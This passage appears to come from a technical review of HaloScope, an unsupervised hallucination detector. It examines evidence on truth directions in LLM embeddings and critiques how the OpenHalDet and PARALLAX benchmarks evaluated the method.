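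Another test used features already present in LIAR, a dataset of public statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, the methods predicted it. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all of them still predicted political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined at least 128 principal components of the paired differences, so truth was apparently present in the later components but not in the first. HaloScope's score depends mostly on the first one or two directions.

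Some statements have no correct answer, and a truth detector should score them near the middle. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments and measured what share of the variance in the scores came from the mathematics. That share would be nearly 100% for a good detector and 50% for one whose scores varied as much on the value judgments as on the mathematics. No unsupervised method reached 60%, although some separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. A direction can therefore separate correct from incorrect answers and still give confident scores to statements that are neither true nor false.

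They also varied the share of correct solutions in the training data. CCS and the top component did much worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual, or better, when every one was incorrect. In theory, normalization should remove the truth signal in both cases. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising and don't fully explain it. The result means that the share of false answers alone doesn't predict when these methods fail.

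Cluster normalization wasn't a solution here either. They tried it on part of their tests and report that it doesn't change their conclusions.

The same limit appears in methods that don't look for a direction. *Internal coherence maximization*, from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), searches for a set of labels that fit together logically and that the model can predict from one another. In one test, the "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt only asked which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, which is expected because nothing in the data or the prompt indicated that mentioning the sun mattered.

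### Models trained to give wrong answers

A model's embeddings might represent what is true or only what the model is about to say, and these usually coincide. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated them by fine-tuning models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 7 = 29 and rejects 12 + 7 = 19. They did this for eight base models and 12 datasets, producing 96 fine-tuned models.

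They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output should fail there, while one that had learned truth should still work. To compare the methods, they calculated how much of the gap each probe recovered between a weak and a strong reference probe:

recovered share = (AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

The average AUROC is 0.53 for a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 0.87 for a supervised probe on Alice's hard questions.

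| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | (not applicable) |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Top component of differences | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The first column is encouraging for unsupervised methods. A recovered share of 0.54 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 when the model's own answers are deliberately wrong. Mallen and colleagues also found that CCS and the top component rarely switched to predicting Bob's answers. Supervised probes on late layers sometimes did, so the choice of layer mattered more for them.

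The second column is closer to how HaloScope works, because the methods train on everything without first picking out the easy or trustworthy cases. Here the AUROC falls to about 0.58 for CCS and about 0.65 for the top component, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose the orientation. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the two methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. They don't isolate the reason, but the full collection contains both Bob's rule and the truth, and mixes easy and hard questions.

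Bob's mistakes differ from ordinary hallucinations because the fine-tuned model still contains the information needed to answer correctly, so there is a truth signal to find. When a model generates a false birthplace for an obscure writer, it may contain no information about the right one. A direction that represents what the model has learned can't detect that error, although a direction that represents its lack of information might.

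### Where truth does come first

The most encouraging evidence comes from short, simple statements. Marks and Tegmark used sets of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and found that the true and false statements separate along the top principal components. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that Marks and Tegmark's probes also carried over between topics and sentence structures. Finding these components requires no labels, so HaloScope's central idea is right for these statements, and the direction of greatest variation has a lot to do with truth.

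Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth. They also tested Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probes on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France", and accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation with two directions. One, t_G, points towards "true" for every statement. The other, t_P, points towards "true" for affirmative statements and towards "false" for negated ones. If the two directions are perpendicular and the centre is at zero, the statements lie at these positions:

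| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | t_G + t_P | −t_G − t_P |
| Negated | t_G − t_P | −t_G + t_P |

A probe that learns only from affirmative statements will point along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between the average scores of true and false ones is then

2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

The probe works if t_G is longer than t_P, gives random results if they are equally long, and ranks the statements backwards if t_P is longer.

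Poulis and colleagues found all three cases in the layers of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. Accordingly, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but classified them well from the middle layers onward. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property of truth directions.

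This could affect HaloScope, which worked best at layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-7b, an older model with the same number of layers. If its layers develop in a similar way, HaloScope used embeddings that were still affected by negation. In a collection with as many negated as affirmative answers, t_P does not separate true answers from false ones on average but still adds variance, so it acts as a nuisance direction. TruthfulQA may be especially prone to this problem because many good answers to questions about misconceptions begin with a denial.

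### Why uniform statements are easier

Statements about cities have almost the same length and wording, and they all end with a full stop. They differ mainly in the city and country they name. These differences cause a lot of variation in the embeddings in total, but it is spread over many directions, while the difference between true and false lies along the same direction for every statement.

Suppose the differences between places add a variance of 0.5 along each of 200 directions, for a total of 100. If half the statements are false and the means of the true and false groups are 2 apart, truth adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 along its direction. That direction then has the largest variance, 1.5, although truth accounts for only about 1% of the total. If half the statements are also long and half short, with group means 4 apart along a different direction, length adds 0.25 × 16 = 4 along that direction.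 The length direction then has the largest variance.

Mallen and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that uniform text matters. They compared three ways of writing the questions for Mistral-7B: one template for all questions, a random mixture of at least ten templates, and a mixture in which every text ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?" The table shows the share of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions.

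| Probe | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed, with a shared ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Top component | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Top component, trained on all questions | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |

Mixing templates barely reduced the supervised probe's performance, so the embeddings still contained the truth signal. The unsupervised methods lost nearly all of their performance. A shared ending restored most of it, and the top component did better than it had with a single template. These results come from one model, but the differences are very large.

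HaloScope's answers resemble the mixed templates more than the city statements. They vary in length and form, and each embedding comes from the answer's last token, which also varies. Adding the same question after every answer and reading the embedding there might help, and checking an answer would still take only one pass through the model. The question would also affect the result, since Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to evaluate a statement changes the truth direction considerably. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. But the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic work on facts.

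The city statements are also split evenly between true and false, unlike the data in HaloScope's setting. The even split helps component analysis find the direction, and Marks and Tegmark could then read truth from the sign of the projection. Under the shift model, HaloScope's squared score would fail on such a split.

### Does one truth direction work for every task?

A company's unlabeled collection would contain many kinds of questions, so it matters whether truth has the same direction in all of them. Azizian and colleagues trained supervised probes on answers that Qwen 2.5 7B generated for seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. A judge model labeled the answers for correctness. Probes transferred well between similar general-knowledge datasets such as TriviaQA and NQ, but they usually performed much worse when transferred between less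 similar datasets.

Azizian and colleagues attribute this to geometry. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, though the TriviaQA and NQ probes had a cosine above 0.7. They call the low values "near-orthogonal", which is too strong for the upper end of that range. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Pairs with higher cosines transferred better (a correlation of 0.59), but this explains only about a third of the variation in transfer.

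Other studies also found that the directions differ. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models with up to about 8 billion weights. No two tasks had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most pairs were within 0.17 of zero. Poulis and colleagues found that transfer depends on difficulty even when the subject stays the same. A probe trained to check whether exactly two cities in a list of two are in France had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. But a probe trained on single arithmetic operations reached 0.96 on simple facts about cities, so some directions carry over between very different subjects.

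Azizian and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as seven separate ones, so one direction can serve several tasks if it is trained on labels from all of them. When they left a task out of the training, the probe's performance on that task dropped substantially.

An unsupervised method has no labels with which to combine the truth directions of different tasks. Suppose a collection contains m tasks of equal size, each with its own truth direction, perpendicular to the others. Each direction gets only 1/m of the variance that truth would add in a collection with one task. If the average embeddings of true and false answers are 2 apart and 30% of answers are false, truth adds a variance of 0.84 with one task, 0.42 per direction with two, and 0.12 per direction with seven. Differences between tasks also add variance. Two equally large tasks whose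 average embeddings are 6 apart add 9 along the line between those averages, more than ten times the 0.84 that truth adds with one task.

HaloScope's original experiments avoided this problem by factorizing each dataset separately. A company could do the same by sorting its questions into groups first, but each group would have fewer unlabeled answers.

### What could lead in raw generations?

The table lists some features that could outrank truth in a collection of a model's own answers, with evidence from the studies described in this section.

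| Feature | Evidence | How close it is to HaloScope's setting |
|---|---|---|
| Topic or task | Generated answers cluster by dataset, and correctness is secondary | Same kind of text, but several datasets together |
| Wording and format | Mixed templates defeat unsupervised probes | Contrast pairs, and the prompts vary rather than the answers |
| Negation | Reverses probes in early layers | Short written statements and supervised probes |
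| Opinions and political leaning | Often found instead of truth | Contrast pairs |
| Refusal | Conjecture | |
| Answer length | Conjecture | |
| Familiarity of the subject | Conjecture | |

The evidence about topic is the closest to HaloScope's setting, but it comes from a t-SNE plot by Azizian and colleagues. The t-SNE method tries to keep similar points together and doesn't preserve distances or variances. The plot makes it likely that the leading direction of the pooled answers would separate tasks, but doesn't measure whether it does. It also provides little evidence about topics within one dataset.

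An unsupervised direction could pick up refusals instead of truth. Suppose 10% of the replies are refusals such as "I have no comment", and they lie 6 away from the other answers along some direction. They add 0.1 × 0.9 × 36 = 3.24 to the variance, compared with 0.84 for truth in the usual example. After centring, the refusals are at 5.4 and the other answers at −0.6, so the refusals' squared scores are 81 times as high, and HaloScope would flag them. Only an evaluation that excludes refusals would show that the direction is unrelated to truth.

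Answer length could have a similar effect. Long and short answers may end in different kinds of token, and the instruction to answer concisely only partly removes this difference. ROUGE-L labels tend to mark full sentences as false, so a direction that only measured length could score above chance.

Familiarity is the most interesting of the three because it would be useful for detecting false answers. Models presumably make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so a direction that separated familiar subjects from obscure ones would rank many false answers correctly. But it would miss the confident misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, and it would give similar scores to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, familiarity could also explain the part of the effective-rank difference that came from the questions, but so could difficulty or topic.

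Most of these possibilities are easy to check. Anyone who has computed the singular directions can record answer length, refusals and the source of each question without truth labels, then correlate them with the projections. If the first direction closely tracks answer length, for example, its scores shouldn't be used as pseudo-labels. Familiarity is harder to check. The most direct test would be to sample several answers to each question, label them, and see whether the membership score still separates true from false answers to the same question.

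## Do later benchmarks confirm the method?

HaloScope did poorly in two benchmarks from 2026. In OpenHalDet, published in June, Li and colleagues measured average AUROCs of 57 to 61 on question answering, compared with 72 to 94 for the smaller models in the original experiments. In *PARALLAX*, published a month earlier, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that it performed near chance on five of six datasets. But both teams changed the method considerably, so the low scores don't show whether the original version works on newer models.

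### OpenHalDet

OpenHalDet generates each model's answers once and gives every detector the same answers and the same GPT-4o-mini labels. It splits each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Two of HaloScope's three authors, Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li, also co-wrote the benchmark, so the low scores came from a team that knew the method.

The table shows average AUROCs over the eight question-answering datasets, with SAPLMA as the supervised probe.

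| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 60.57 | 60.89 | 59.23 | 56.64 |
| CCS | 55.51 | 53.82 | 58.24 | 61.70 |
| Perplexity | 75.99 | 71.24 | 66.64 | 67.20 |
| SAPLMA | 81.03 | 76.04 | 80.88 | 73.98 |

HaloScope was 15 to 22 points behind SAPLMA, though some gap is expected because SAPLMA learns from real labels. It also trailed perplexity by 7 to 15 points, which is a worse result because perplexity needs no training. In the original study, HaloScope had beaten perplexity on every dataset. HaloScope's lead over CCS shrank to between 1 and 7 points with three of the models, and it trailed CCS by 5 points with Qwen3-14B.

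HaloScope is still much faster than methods that compare several answers. In a timing test on 100 examples per dataset, it took about 5 seconds, while most of the detectors that generate five extra answers to each question took more than 430 seconds. Perplexity was slightly faster than HaloScope, at about 4.5 seconds.

The results were no better on most other tasks. On predicting calls to software tools, HaloScope scored 57 to 62 and SAPLMA 86 to 93. On XSum, a summarization dataset, HaloScope scored 52 to 54, compared with 75.84 on summaries in the original study. XSum is hard for every detector, though, and SAPLMA reached only 57 to 67. A larger model didn't help either. With Llama-3.3-70B on seven selected datasets, HaloScope averaged 61 and SAPLMA 76.

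HaloScope came closest to SAPLMA on multiple-choice questions. SAPLMA's average lead on the three multiple-choice datasets (ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and Belebele) was 1 to 10 points, depending on the model, compared with 13 to 17 over all 17 datasets. Multiple-choice answers should be just an option letter, so they vary little in wording and length. The smaller lead fits the earlier evidence that methods without labels do better on uniform text, but differences in the datasets' subject and difficulty could also explain it.

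### How reliable are the scores?

Three of the datasets also appeared in the original experiments, where HaloScope scored between 76 and 79 on them with LLaMA-2-7b. These are its scores in OpenHalDet:

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 59.52 | 59.52 | 60.96 | 56.08 |
| TriviaQA | 56.30 | 56.30 | 59.42 | 54.01 |
| CoQA | 60.27 | 60.27 | 51.00 | 58.74 |

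HaloScope's scores for the two Llama models are the same on all three, and match to two decimals on nine of the 17 datasets, while SAPLMA's scores differ on every one. Two models with different answers and embeddings should almost never produce such matches, so some results for one model were probably copied to the other by mistake. Li and colleagues don't comment on this. The Qwen scores don't have this problem and are just as low.

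The benchmark also uses the test set to determine whether high or low scores from each detector indicate hallucination, so it apparently reports an AUROC of 40 as 60. None of its per-dataset scores is below 50. This favors HaloScope by hiding any reversed rankings, one of the method's main weaknesses.

Because the rule takes the better orientation, a detector that scores answers at random would average more than 50. The TruthfulQA test set for Llama-3.2-3B has 154 answers. If half are false, the standard error at chance is 4.7 points, and a random detector would average about 54. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with only 33 test answers, a random detector would average about 59, so HaloScope's 74.35 there with both Llama models is weak evidence that it works on code. On TriviaQA, with 1,964 test answers, a random detector would average only about 51, so HaloScope's scores of 54 to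 59 are probably above chance, but not by much.

### What did OpenHalDet change?

The OpenHalDet version averages the embeddings of each answer's tokens, by default from the last layer in its stored features. It centres these averages and finds up to 15 principal components. It scores each answer by the length of its projection onto the first k components, without the singular-value weights.

Li and colleagues choose k and the orientation by AUROC on the training labels. They then try 17 thresholds between the 10th and 90th percentiles. For each threshold, they turn the scores into pseudo-labels, train a logistic regression classifier on them and measure its AUROC against the true training labels. They train the final classifier on the pseudo-labels from the threshold with the highest AUROC.

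This version therefore uses more real labels than the original study, with about 460 labeled training answers on TruthfulQA compared with 100 validation answers. The final classifier trains on pseudo-labels, so the real labels are used to set only three things, but a lack of labels can't explain the low scores.

The threshold may be poorly chosen. Each embedding has several thousand numbers, so with only 460 training answers, logistic regression can reproduce almost any set of pseudo-labels. Its AUROC on those answers then mostly measures how accurate the pseudo-labels are, and is a poor guide to how the classifier will do on new answers. The benchmark's held-out validation answers would have been a better test.

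Logistic regression is also poorly suited to HaloScope's two-sided score, because a linear classifier can flag only one end of a direction and may flag the wrong one. The network in the original method can, in principle, learn to flag both ends.

### PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu compare 22 detection methods on six datasets. They test twelve models but run HaloScope only on Llama-3.3-70B. Their main concern is that detectors can score well on popular datasets by picking up differences in the text. To measure this, they compare the wording of answers with that of the reference answers, without using the model's embeddings.

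The table gives AUROCs on a scale from 0 to 1. DRIFT is their own supervised probe, which uses the differences between embeddings at four upper layers.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
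| Text comparison | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | n/a | 0.77 |

A wrong orientation can't explain HaloScope's five low scores, because reversing a score of 0.48 gives only 0.52. HaloScope did better on HaluBench, but not as well as the text comparison.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their HaloScope as scoring "reconstruction error from a truncated SVD", which is a different quantity from the original score. The squared length of a centred embedding f splits into two parts:

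‖f‖² = Σⱼ ⟨f, vⱼ⟩² + ‖f − Σⱼ ⟨f, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ‖², with j running from 1 to k

The first part is the squared projection onto the top k directions, which HaloScope uses in weighted form. The second part is the reconstruction error, which measures how much of the embedding lies outside the hallucination subspace.

Reconstruction error and squared projection can give opposite results. In the earlier five-answer example with k = 1, the lone answer has a squared projection of 16 and a reconstruction error of 0, while the others have a squared projection of 1 and an error of 0.25. A detector based on reconstruction error would therefore give its lowest hallucination score to the one answer that HaloScope flags. Reconstruction error can still help detect false answers if they are more scattered in every direction, because both scores would then be higher for them. However, it doesn't test the idea that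 the leading directions capture hallucinations.

This version may not have produced the scores in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, Hussain and Kantarcioglu mention re-running several detectors, apparently including HaloScope, in April 2026 with "corrected official code". If the table comes from that re-run, the description may be out of date.

### Were the PARALLAX datasets a fair test?

Even the original score might have done badly on these datasets. Four of the six supply ready-made answers for the model to read instead of having it write its own. The same seems true of the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench. Their answers are supposedly freely generated, but the paper lists one fixed number of true and false answers for each dataset, and different models would make different numbers of mistakes.

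Four of the datasets, including TruthfulQA and HaluBench, contain equal numbers of true and false answers. Under the shift model, the squared score fails at this balance, so near-chance scores on HaluEval, MedHallu and TruthfulQA would be unsurprising for the original method too. On Legal and RAGTruth, the only datasets with uneven classes, the supervised probes did no better than HaloScope.

Some results also suggest errors in the experiments or the write-up. SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval, while DRIFT scored 0.96 on the same answers, so the embeddings contained information that SAPLMA should have been able to use at least partly. On HaluBench, HaloScope and three quite different methods all scored exactly 0.67. That could be a coincidence, or all four may have picked up the same simple feature of the text.

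The text and the tables disagree in several places:

| Result | In the text or a figure | In a table |
|---|---|---|
| HaloScope and four other baselines on HaluBench | 0.49 to 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| All methods on RAGTruth | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Text comparison on HaluBench | About 0.50 | 0.77 |

DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results table but 0.89 in another table meant to verify the high scores. The discrepancy in the text comparison matters most for the paper's argument, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of textual clues, but a score of 0.77 means that the wording alone separates many of the true and false answers.

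The results show that a plausible version of HaloScope can fail completely, even on ready-made answers that differ greatly in wording, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how well the method works.

### How many labels does a supervised probe need?

PARALLAX is more useful for judging how much labeling HaloScope avoids. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained two probes, DRIFT and SAPLMA, on 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 or all of the TruthfulQA training examples, and averaged each result over ten random samples. Both probes came close to their best performance with 250 labels.

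A separate test suggests that even fewer labeled examples may be enough. The best single method was about as accurate with 130 examples as with the full TruthfulQA training set. On HaluBench, its performance hardly changed between 20 examples and 400. On RAGTruth, results were unstable even with 400 examples, but no probe worked well there.

The original HaloScope already uses 100 labels to choose its settings. If these results apply to a model's own answers, labeling 150 more would be enough to train a probe that does much better than HaloScope, based on OpenHalDet's evidence. This is uncertain because the ready-made answers may differ in simple ways that a probe can learn quickly.

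The timing test in OpenHalDet, by contrast, seems to favor HaloScope, which averaged 68.5 to SAPLMA's 58.3. The test used up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, with about 60 for training and 20 for testing. With the same model and datasets but the full training sets, HaloScope averaged 61.2 and SAPLMA 72.5. SAPLMA may have had too few labels in the small test, especially since OpenHalDet implements it as a neural network with two hidden layers, while PARALLAX uses logistic regression.

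But 20 test answers are far too few to compare detectors. If half are false, the standard error is about 12 points for one dataset and about 6 for the average of four. Choosing the better orientation on such small test sets would also raise a random detector's average to around 60. SAPLMA's 58.3 is therefore about what a random detector would score, and HaloScope's 68.5 is only slightly better.

### Comparisons in papers about other detectors

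Researchers also use HaloScope as a baseline for their own methods, but these comparisons can be hard to interpret. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025) report that their detector, EigenTrack, reached an AUROC of 0.89 on LLaMA-7B and outperformed HaloScope. EigenTrack tracks the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance as the model writes and feeds them to a small recurrent network. That network is trained on labeled answers, so some of its advantage may come from the labels.

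The test also used an unusual kind of hallucination. Ettori and colleagues gave the model a passage with either its own question or an unrelated one that another model had written. They counted answers to the passage's own question as factual and answers to the unrelated one as hallucinated, and used a judge model to check them. A detector can do well in this test by noticing that the question doesn't fit the passage, before the model answers, even if it can't recognize false answers to ordinary questions.

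Some benchmarks measure consistency instead of truth. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe to find the separate claims in an answer and estimate how uncertain each one is. Each claim's label is the share of the model's other sampled answers that don't support it. Suppose a model always says that Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1901, when the correct year is 1903. Every sample supports the false claim, so its label is 0, the same as for a correct claim that every sample supports.

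Scoring HaloScope against these labels would measure how well it predicts disagreement between samples. Disagreement often indicates error, but HaloScope's advantage over sampling methods should be greatest for mistakes that a model makes consistently, and these labels can't be used to test for that advantage.

### The versions side by side

| | Du and colleagues (original) | Li and colleagues | Hussain and Kantarcioglu |
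|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | The model's own | The model's own | Mostly or entirely ready-made |
| Layer | Best on validation labels | Last one stored, by default | Not stated |
| Token | Last | Average over the answer | Not stated for HaloScope |
| Score | Weighted squared projections | Length of the projection, unweighted | Reconstruction error |
| Classifier | Neural network | Logistic regression | None described |
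| Real labels used by the method | 100, for its settings | All training labels, for k, orientation and threshold | None |
| AUROC, in percent | 72 to 94 with the smaller models | 57 to 61 on average for question answering | 48 to 51 on five datasets, 67 on one |

Park and colleagues came closest to replicating HaloScope on newer models when they ran it as a baseline for their own detector, TSV. Their team includes Du, so the test isn't independent. HaloScope scored 73 to 76 on TriviaQA, which shows that it can still come close to its original results with models newer than LLaMA-2. In OpenHalDet, its best TriviaQA score with any of the four main models was about 14 points below 73.

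### What could explain the fall?

Different truth labels may explain HaloScope's lower scores in later benchmarks. With labels from a judge, it scored only about 63 on TruthfulQA in the study by Park and colleagues and 56 to 61 in OpenHalDet. OpenHalDet also excludes refusals, which may be easy for a detector to separate from other answers.

But harder labels should also have lowered the scores of SAPLMA, a supervised probe, and they apparently didn't. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA scored 83 to 92 in OpenHalDet and 82 to 84 in the study by Park and colleagues, so a detector trained on labels could separate true from false answers at least as well in OpenHalDet. On TruthfulQA, it scored 75 to 86 in OpenHalDet, compared with about 70 in the other study, where the switch to a judge had lowered its score. Whatever went wrong in OpenHalDet therefore affected HaloScope much more than SAPLMA.

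The layer is a stronger candidate, because the original method worked best in the first half of the model. The last layer contains information about truth, because SAPLMA also uses the last available layer by default in OpenHalDet. In PARALLAX, DRIFT, using one layer of Llama-3.3-70B at a time, was more accurate at deeper layers. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC rose from 0.61 a fifth of the way through the model to 0.72 four fifths of the way through. But unlike a supervised probe, HaloScope needs a truth direction with high variance, so the best layer for one may be bad for the other.

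Averaging over the answer's tokens may hurt HaloScope for the same reason. An average reflects every word in the answer, so differences in wording and topic could dominate the leading directions. Averaging might instead help by removing the influence of whichever token comes last, but neither benchmark tests whether it helps or hurts.

The missing singular-value weights probably matter least, since leaving them out lowered the original method's score by less than 4 points on every dataset tested. Replacing the neural network with logistic regression could matter more, but it could either raise or lower the score.

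The remaining explanation, which is less favorable to the method, is that OpenHalDet's answers may be longer and more varied. Du and colleagues asked for concise answers, but OpenHalDet's prompts for open-ended questions don't appear to include that instruction. In the experiments by Mallen and colleagues, varied wording hardly affected supervised probes but made unsupervised ones nearly useless. If the same thing happened here, using the original layer, token and classifier would not restore the scores, and HaloScope would have a basic problem with the kind of answers that chatbots normally give.

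The missing comparison is a run of the original method on OpenHalDet's answers and labels. Changing one thing at a time, starting with the layer, would show how much each change lowers the scores. OpenHalDet's code can already store embeddings from every layer, so this wouldn't need a new pipeline. The run should use the same 100 labeled answers to choose the settings and the orientation, and report the test scores without flipping them. It should also include a probe trained on those 100 answers alone, a baseline missing from the original study.
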